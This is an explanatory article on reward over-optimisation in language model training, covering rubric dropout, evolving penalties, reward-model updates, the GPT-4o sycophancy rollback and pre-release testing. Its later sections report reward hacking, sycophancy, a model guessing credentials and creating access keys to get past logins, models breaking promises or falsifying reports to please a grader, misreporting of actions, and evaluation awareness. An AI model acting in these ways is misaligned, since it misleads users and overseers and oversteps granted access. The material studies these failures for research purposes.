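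*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarising Reddit posts, using three model sizes and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, and the formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With weak regularisation, models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. Penalising length didn't solve the over-optimisation problem.

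This happens partly because the loss depends only on the difference between c and r. Suppose the starting model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 10% each, and training lowers these to 5% and 1%. The loss falls because the rejected answer has lost more, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared, some of which may be worse than either. However, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality at first improved as the probability of chosen answers fell, and declined only later.

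Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, propose giving each pair less influence as the assistant moves away from it. They multiply the loss for a pair by

weight = (new ÷ old probability of the chosen answer) × (new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)

and cap the weight so that a few pairs can't dominate. In the example, the weight is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so the pair now counts for a twentieth of what it did. As the weights of more pairs shrink, training gradually stops by itself.

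With weak regularisation, ordinary DPO peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version stayed level or kept improving, and its KL divergence settled at about 30. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 rated the weighted version's answers above the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. The weighted version gained only a little on two general benchmarks, and another method that penalises drift more strongly did slightly better on one of them.

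The weighting addresses drift but doesn't change the comparisons. If annotators chose answers with false promises, the assistant will still learn to make them. Sampling fresh answers during training wouldn't fix this. Raychev and colleagues used a version of DPO that samples this way, and their story-writing model still got worse once it had learned to satisfy a flawed judge.

### Matching the limit to the error

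A short trial run gives the developer the most useful information for choosing a limit. In this run, the developer scores the optimised answers with several reward models and has experts check a sample of them.

| What the trial shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models disagree more as training continues | Each has its own errors on unfamiliar answers | An ensemble, ideally from different pre-training runs |
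| Quality rises, then falls as answers become strange | The policy has left the answers the reward model knows | A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop |
| A few answers get enormous scores | Heavy-tailed errors or unstable training | A bounded reward |
| One quality falls while the total reward rises | The reward lets other qualities make up for it | A minimum for that quality |
| Reward models agree, but experts reject the answers | A bias that the reward models share | Better labels or a separate check |
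| DPO peaks early in its first pass through the data | The policy has left the stored comparisons | Importance weights or fewer steps |

A KL penalty and a bounded reward add little overhead, so it makes sense to use both from the start when training with PPO. An ensemble adds more and is worth using only if its members score the optimised answers differently. In the shop example, they would probably all give the false promise a very high score. Stopping early would then limit how often the assistant makes that promise, but training it not to make the promise would require a check against the refund rules or a reward that developers correct during training.

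## Changing the reward while training runs

When the reward is fixed, a trick that raises the score at step 100 still raises it at step 500, so the policy uses it more and more. The reward also becomes less accurate as the policy's answers become less like those used to build the reward. Stopping early or penalising drift limits the damage but leaves the reward unchanged. A developer can instead change the reward during training by varying which criteria count, penalising unwanted behaviours as they appear, or updating the reward model.

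### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

Large rubric datasets contain many generic criteria, such as that an answer should be well organised. A policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary can meet that criterion on every prompt, whatever the content. *Rubric Dropout* makes such tricks less dependable. At each training step, it removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, keeps at least three, and scores answers on the rest:

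reward = weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets ÷ total weight of the kept criteria

The judge still marks all the criteria in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

All the answers to a prompt must be scored on the same criteria. Suppose two identical replies to the customer with the broken parcel each meet the same three of six criteria. If three criteria were drawn at random for each reply separately, one reply might be scored on the three it meets and get 1, while the other was scored on the three it misses and got 0. GRPO would then reinforce one reply and discourage an identical one. Drawing the criteria once for both replies ensures that they get the same score.

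Dropout makes some advantages less reliable than others without changing what the reward favours on average. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, and two replies both lead their group by 4 points on the full rubric. The first gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the second leads by 1 point on each of four. With dropout, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first reply's lead is 4 points half the time and 0 the other half, while the second's is between 1 and 3 points seven times out of eight. Noisy rewards slow learning, so a trick that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

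Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. One medical rubric concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow. Three of its 16 criteria reward roughly the same statement, that the injury becomes rare after age five, and one of the three requires it to be in a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If dropout removes eight criteria at random at each training step, it removes all three in only 10% of steps. In the rest, at least one of them still rewards the statement. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and removes whole groups, so it removes all three about half the time.

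### How much dropout helped

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each model's answers to questions from two other benchmarks. Claude didn't supply the reward because it costs at least 20 times as much per token.

Without dropout, both judges' scores for the largest medical model rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. A constant difference in leniency between the judges would not explain this divergence. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer ran to the length limit.

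The table gives Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Field and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

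Dropping half the criteria did not help the smallest medical model, and dropping 60% lowered the largest one's score to 27.7. The 3-point gain for the 4-billion-parameter medical model is doubtful because a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, no better than without dropout. The other figures in the table come from single runs, so gains of a point or two in medicine could be chance. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest science model are harder to attribute to chance.

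Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of field and size. The 2.8-point difference comes from comparing Block Dropout with the weaker of the two medical runs just mentioned. Averaging both runs of each method reduces the difference to less than 1 point.

Dropout mostly slowed the decline in quality and did little to raise the peak. The largest medical model's best score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with it. A developer who had saved the science model near step 200, without using dropout, would have had a model that scored 67.5, well above any score in the table. Dropout therefore seems most useful to developers who can't afford to run a reference judge often enough to know when to stop training.

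The researchers also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the sampled answers. Claude's average score for the largest medical model fell to 27.0, from 28.2 without any intervention. The researchers suspect that these criteria were often the ones the policy was learning to exploit.

### Adding penalties for new habits

Dropout works only with the criteria already in the rubric. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, write new ones during training. Their method, Dynalize, starts with a reward model and subtracts half a point for each penalty that an answer triggers:

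reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Every five steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers and their scores. It looks for flaws in answers that scored above their group's average, because training already discourages the others. If it finds the same flaw in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a penalty with a short description. A second check discards the penalty if an existing one covers the same behaviour. A smaller judge then checks every new answer against the current list. A penalty leaves the list when the sampled answers stop triggering it.

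The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to people in counselling and writing short stories. The reward models had learned from the preferences of psychologists and readers. Language models scored the results on separate benchmarks, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| Task and reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
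| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Unlike dropout, the penalties raised the best score as well as the final one, so they achieved something that stopping early could not.

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The counselling penalties covered habits such as asking several questions at once, offering a menu of options and explaining at length why an exercise works. In one test conversation, a client said that irritation "kinda took over". The model trained without penalties answered with several paragraphs and a bulleted list of exercises, while the model trained with them asked what that had looked like in the moment.

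Much of the benefit was in style. Late in training, the model with penalties scored 0.37 points higher for natural communication than the other model had at its best, but only 0.07 higher for clinical accuracy. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, but two other judges also found clear gains by the end of training. No run used a fixed list of penalties from the start, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from updating the list. A fixed penalty for formulaic replies might have achieved some of it.

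The method suits visible, repeated habits better than factual errors. GLM 5.2 couldn't detect a false promise of an instant refund unless it had the shop's rules. Even then, a half-point penalty might be too small. In the earlier example, a reward model scored the false promise at 1.2 and the honest offer at 0.4, so one penalty would still leave the false promise ahead by 0.3.

### Old exploits return and new ones appear

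Baldo and colleagues also tested whether training on whole conversations would prevent these habits, since a reward model that sees earlier replies might detect the repetition. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward was their average score. With the reward model alone, benchmark scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The policy returned to some of the same exploits, including stacked questions and menus of options, and developed new ones, such as ending with a stock question about whether there was anything else to discuss. Penalties again kept the benchmark scores high.

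The researchers then tried to repair the reward model. They used replies from earlier training runs to build about 15,000 pairs. Each pair had a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and a reply that triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a policy trained on it still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways. One of the new penalties was for curt sign-offs such as "Night." The extra pairs had trained the reward model to score padding lower, so the curt sign-offs may be another overcorrection, like the one Fein and colleagues found for length.

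Repairing a rubric before training, as RubricArmor does, has a similar limit, because the policy may later produce bad answers that the attacking model never tried.

### Writing new criteria from pairs of answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria to a rubric instead of penalties to a reward model. In its example, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds the true but irrelevant fact that the calcium carbonate it forms dissolves slightly in acid. The rubric does not distinguish between them. The method compares pairs of answers like these and turns the differences into new criteria, which can reward a useful feature or penalize an error.

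Dynalize can detect a flaw only if it appears in answers to several prompts, whereas comparing two replies can reveal a flaw that occurs only once. For example, a shop could notice that only one of two replies promises a refund before the parcel is returned.

But a wrong comparison produces a bad criterion. The paper criticizes only the second limewater answer, but the first is wrong because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion based on that comparison could reward a false statement. Similarly, a comparison made without the refund rules could produce a criterion that rewards instant refunds, and the policy would then learn to promise them.

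### Keeping the reward model up to date

A reward model usually can't match people's preferences perfectly on every answer, so training makes it most accurate on the kinds of answer it has seen most. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers wouldn't solve this, because the best reward model for those answers generally isn't the best one for the trained policy's answers.

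The direct remedy is to have people compare the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and repeat. This teaches the reward model about behaviour that the starting model never showed, but each round takes annotators' time. Annotators who check answers poorly, like the hurried raters Wen and colleagues tested, would also pass their mistakes on to the new reward model.

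Updating the reward frequently is easier when the labels are certain. Gul and colleagues could retrain a classifier every 25 steps because they knew whether each conversation came from a real user or the simulator. Nobody has labels that certain for helpfulness. Developers can have an existing reward model compare the new answers, as Meta did for Llama 3, but that passes on the existing model's errors.

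### Reusing old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model without new labels by changing how much each old comparison counts. They weight each pair of answers with the formula that Nguyen and colleagues used for DPO, which multiplies the factors by which the two answers' probabilities have changed. If the policy has become twice as likely to write each answer, the pair counts four times as much. This gives the most weight to the old comparisons that most resemble what the policy writes now.

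Each time the researchers update the reward model, they also start measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original model. They reason that the updated reward model should be accurate near the current policy, so further training should stay close to it.

To separate the effects of these changes, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A larger "gold" reward model labelled the comparisons and scored the results against reference summaries.

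| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| KL penalty measured from a later policy, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Both changes, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Both changes, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the starting point of the KL penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, but less. The reweighting may have contributed little because the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which makes them nearly equal. A pair that has become a million times more probable counts at most 1.4% more. Without this step, a few pairs would dominate, because the probability of a whole answer can change by an enormous factor. These gains come from one run of each version.

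The full method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in all six combinations of model and task. With two rounds of retraining, the gains ranged from 3 to 28 points and were smallest on chatbot requests. In one timing test, it increased total training time from 549 minutes to 653. But reweighting can only emphasise comparisons that exist. If none of them includes a false promise of a refund, they provide no evidence for training the reward model that such promises are bad.

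Changing the reward too often can also destabilise training. When Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model more frequently, the final results were worse. They think this is because PPO's reward-predicting network has to start again with each new reward model. GRPO has no such network, so it may tolerate more frequent changes.

### Reading the policy's internal state

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. Apologies are appropriate only in some conversations, such as when a customer complains about a broken parcel, but the policy learned to exploit the high scores and apologised persistently until training collapsed.

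The R2M method updates the reward model at every step and gives it the policy's hidden states as well as the text of the answer. Hidden states are the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes the prompt and answer. The researchers found that these states were more alike for two answers that people had labelled the same way than for two with different labels. R2M adds a small component that combines the hidden states with the reward model's reading of the text. It then updates only that component and the final scoring layer, which takes little computation.

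R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 29.5% to 35.6% with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Updating the scoring layer without the hidden states raised the win rate to 32.0%. In a similar experiment with another training algorithm, replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, so the states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

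However, R2M uses its own scores to label the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If apologies already score highest, each update could strengthen the bias. An additional training term widens the gaps between scores, which would help if the ranking is right but make the problem worse if it is wrong. The apology case illustrates the problem R2M is meant to solve, but Huang and colleagues didn't test whether R2M would have prevented the collapse.

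The R2M paper also cites higher rewards during training as evidence that the method works, but a policy exploiting the reward model would also earn higher rewards. The gains on AlpacaEval and on the held-out comparisons are better evidence.

### What should stay the same

A changing reward is harder to monitor than a fixed one. The average reward may fall because the answers got worse or because a new penalty took effect, and it may rise because a random selection of criteria left out the hardest ones. *Rubric Dropout* therefore records the score on the full rubric at every step, even though training uses only part of it. When penalties or reward models change, a developer could rescore saved answers under both the old and the new reward to see how much of a shift in the average came from the change in reward.

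Some criteria should also apply at every step. *Rubric Dropout* suggests, but does not test, giving each criterion its own dropout rate, which would be zero for these. For the shop, they would include the check that an offer follows the refund rules. If training dropped that check half the time, replies containing false promises could earn full marks.

Dropout, reweighted comparisons and R2M take the least work, but they add no new knowledge because they rely on the original criteria or labels. They can help when the policy overuses certain tricks or drifts, but not when nobody checked a fact. New penalties and criteria can add knowledge, but only if the model that writes them has the relevant facts.

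## Testing the trained assistant before release

Developers still have to decide whether a trained assistant is good enough to release, even if they have limited or revised the reward carefully. A high reward isn't enough evidence, because an assistant that has learned to exploit the reward will also score well. Other tests can miss the problem too, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

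### How a sycophantic GPT-4o reached the public

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a much fuller account.

For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. Its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

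The combined model then went through the usual review.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Didn't block the launch |
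| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. But no one explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these concerns against good test results, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

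The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

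### What OpenAI established and what it thought likely

OpenAI states as fact that the update added the thumbs reward, that the release process had no sycophancy test, and that the company launched the update despite testers' doubts. It is less certain about the cause of the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so generally.

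An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while thumbs ratings and similar signals score the flattering one 0.6 higher. If one change moves 15% of the total weight from the primary reward to those signals, the honest reply still leads by

0.85 × 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.25

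Three such changes move 45% of the weight, and the flattering reply then scores 0.05 higher. Even that small lead is enough for GRPO or best-of-n to favour flattery. However, OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, and memory and fresher data may have acted in some other way. Retraining the same model without the thumbs reward would be the most informative experiment, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

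The two statements also describe thumbs ratings differently. The first presents them as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second describes a reward signal based on them that was new to this update. Both can be true if earlier versions used the ratings in another way, but outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the new signal.

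OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- give hands-on testing more weight
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

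In its first statement, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback. It did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than an immediate click, but it has a similar weakness, because users may stay satisfied even after acting on false beliefs. In the study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret.

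### Sycophancy tests in 2026 system cards

Developers describe many of their pre-release tests in system cards, long documents that accompany major new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an automated audit that tests for sycophancy. An investigator model receives one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and acts it out with the model under test. It can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy, defined as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", and encouraging a user's delusions. Each model goes through about 4,100 of these sessions.

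Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models, and it less often claimed to have finished a task that it hadn't. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts that told it to assert claims it knew were false, when it judged them fairly harmless. For example, it could be more willing to tell a shop's customers, on the shop's instructions, that a lost parcel is on its way.

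Anthropic generally kept the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios used in training out of the audit, so the model is less likely to have learned the test. The judge scores every transcript for sycophancy, whatever the subject, so the average score depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. That average can show that one model is more sycophantic than another, but not how often users will encounter sycophancy. Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the two investigators, so the audit would probably miss any form of flattery that Mythos 5 can't detect. Anthropic also acknowledges limited coverage of languages other than English and of very long conversations, which matter for sycophancy because a model may give in to a user only after many messages.

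In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. This resembles the overcorrection that researchers found when they repaired reward models. A test that measured only praise and agreement would have shown only the improvement.

OpenAI's recent published tests concentrate on failures other than sycophancy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on harmful requests, hallucinations, mental health conversations with simulated users, and deception. Its sections on safety and alignment have no heading for sycophancy, though some of these tests may partly cover it. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on a site that collects benchmark results, gives GPT-4o a "sycophancy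 prevalence score" of 14.5, compared with 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. The table omits how the test worked and which version of GPT-4o was used, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

### What a release check needs

A better check would combine four kinds of evidence, because each can miss failures that another would catch.

The shop could test its assistant on true and false customer claims about deadlines, and have staff compare its promises with the refund rules. Neither measure should be used as the reward in training. The measures also have to cover the likely failures. OpenAI's offline evaluations of its GPT-4o update looked good partly because none of them measured sycophancy. A sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem, but only if it included emotional conversations. A test built from factual mistakes could easily miss an assistant that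 encourages someone to send an angry message.

The test also needs enough conversations to detect a change. If the old model wrongly agrees with 10% of false claims and the new one with 15%, about 680 claims per model give an 80% chance of detecting the rise with an ordinary significance test. Rare failures require larger tests. If a dangerous reply occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing none, and a test of 3,000 has a 5% chance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a failure affecting one user in 1,000 would have reached 500,000 people.

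Judges should compare the new model's answers with the previous model's answers to the same prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Blinding removes any bias towards the newer model, but not people's preference for being agreed with. If OpenAI had asked users whether they preferred the answers from its sycophantic update, it would probably have seen another good result, because its A/B test already included side-by-side preferences. It would be better to ask people with no stake in the matter which answer gives sounder advice. For example, they could compare the two models' answers to Reddit posts like those used by Cheng and colleagues, where a community had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The sycophantic update would probably have taken the writer's side more often than the version before it.

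Comparing a new model with the previous one detects only changes. If the previous model already flattered people, a new one that flatters them equally will pass. The developer also needs a fixed standard, such as how often human advisers side with the writer on the same posts.

**Experts who can block the release.** Expert testing was the only check that raised any warning about GPT-4o. If the testers had been able to block the launch until someone explained their unease, they would at least have delayed it. They could have saved the conversations that bothered them for OpenAI to turn into a short test for both models. A few dozen prompts from users with a grievance or a risky plan might have been enough to identify the problem.

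Letting testers block a launch could hold back a good update, because people who are used to one model may dislike any change in tone. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. It therefore seems sensible for an objection to pause the launch while the developer investigates, but not necessarily to cancel it.

Offline scores can't replace tracking outcomes over several weeks, as T-Tech learned when its better-styled assistant closed fewer conversations with live customers. A shop could give its new assistant to a small share of customers, keep a comparison group on the old one, and later check for repeat contacts and whether promised refunds arrived. Choosing an outcome is harder for personal advice. A developer could ask users some weeks later what they did and how it turned out, though people may not recognise a bad result.

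A slower rollout of the GPT-4o update would have exposed fewer people to it. But OpenAI had already tested the model on a small number of users in an A/B test, and measuring what they liked revealed nothing wrong. Return visits might even have risen. Finding the problem would have required reading a sample of conversations or asking about something other than satisfaction. No one knows what a longer study would have found, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. User feedback did help OpenAI notice the problem after launch, so it was more useful for that than for justifying the release.

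### A release that alignment tests stopped

By September 2026, OpenAI was, at least in some cases, holding models back until they passed behaviour tests. It required GPT-6 Astra to pass a set of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends, before making it widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. In its notes on the results, the company cautioned that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

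Later that month, OpenAI shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that it did so because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the tests showed that the model might do things the user hadn't asked for and might describe its own actions inaccurately. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

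With GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI had let good user results outweigh the doubts. The faults also differed in kind, since testers can check a log for actions a model had no permission to take, but must use judgement to decide whether a reply is too supportive. A model can exceed its instructions or misreport its work for many reasons, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is not evidence of reward hacking.

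### Whether one exploit changes behaviour elsewhere

A developer who finds that training rewarded a trick also needs to know whether the model learned only that trick or a broader habit. Anthropic faced this question while training Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer through its screen. A small fraction of the tasks opened on a login page but gave the model no password. The reward favoured attempts to get in anyway by guessing common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123" or, in extreme cases, by creating new access keys.

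Anthropic then tested Mythos 5.1 on other computer tasks whose environments had not shown this flaw in training. It tried to guess the login details every time, and in about 20% of attempts it tried more serious ways around the barrier. In a separate set of unfamiliar computer tasks, it exploited the reward or did something similar about 15% of the time, for example by searching for files that contained the answers.

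Anthropic concluded that the behaviour had generalised. However, every Claude model it tested also guessed credentials in 100% of attempts, and there was no comparison with a model that had never been rewarded for doing so, so the test can't show how much of the behaviour came from the flawed tasks. The test also involved situations much like those in training. Across all the training tasks, an automated check flagged clear misuse of credentials, including failed attempts, in only 0.43% of episodes. The habit seems to have spread readily to similar tasks, but there is no evidence in these figures that the model looked for passwords wherever it could.

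The flawed tasks had passed earlier checks because Anthropic had tested them with less capable models, which couldn't find some of the exploits. An audit later found that about half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic removed these environments from future training runs until it could improve them. A team that upgrades its assistant's base model should try again to exploit the reward, because the new model may find exploits that the old one couldn't.

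### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model could learn the broader habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, even when users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

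The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how an AI model behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. They then measured

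gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when leadership wants them

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. Teaching the model only about the grader's preferences would not have worked, because the model might infer that leadership shared them. Stating the preferences in the prompt could also give misleading results, since a capable model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. The researchers checked the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership. The method usually identified whom the model was trained to please, though it worked less well for the model trained to please users.

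They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at acting on the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

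Another experiment tested whether the model would stay honest in a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

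In each case, the documents described leadership as having the opposite preference. Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version, but multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. Before reading any documents, the late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it became much more honest than the early version. Good results on an honesty test may therefore be poor evidence of how a model behaves when it expects no reward for honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to avoid a penalty.

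They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable unit tests. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On short coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so learning one exploit seems to have made these models more responsive to the grader in general. Two models are too few to show how large this effect usually is, especially when their results differ so much.

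### How far this carries over to chat

Neither Anthropic's login tests nor the experiments by Højmark and colleagues measured a chat assistant trained on helpfulness or user ratings. The o3 results come from one training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Coding tasks contain obvious signs of what earns a reward, such as unit tests. The researchers suggest that in ordinary chat a model might rely on rough ideas of what satisfies users, and reason about its grader only in tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning.

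Anthropic's training records give this some support. An automated rater looked for cases where Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. At the start of reinforcement learning, it found this in most of the longer coding episodes. At the end, the rate was about 5% in tasks meant to train alignment, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which are closer to ordinary chat. The rater could count only reasoning that the model wrote down.

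If flattering answers score higher, training makes an assistant more sycophantic even if the assistant has no concept of a grader. That is enough to explain what OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. The experiments on reward-seeking raise the separate concern that a model may behave well in release tests because it expects good behaviour to earn a high score.

A model may act differently in release tests because it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that the system card gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look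 better or worse than it is.

Developers can reduce this uncertainty by basing some tests on real conversations, with the users' permission and private details removed. After release, they can have the same judges score a sample of live conversations on similar topics. If the assistant agrees with 5% of false claims in the test and 15% of similar false claims from users, the developer has reason to distrust the test. The model may have recognised the test, or the test claims may have been too easy.
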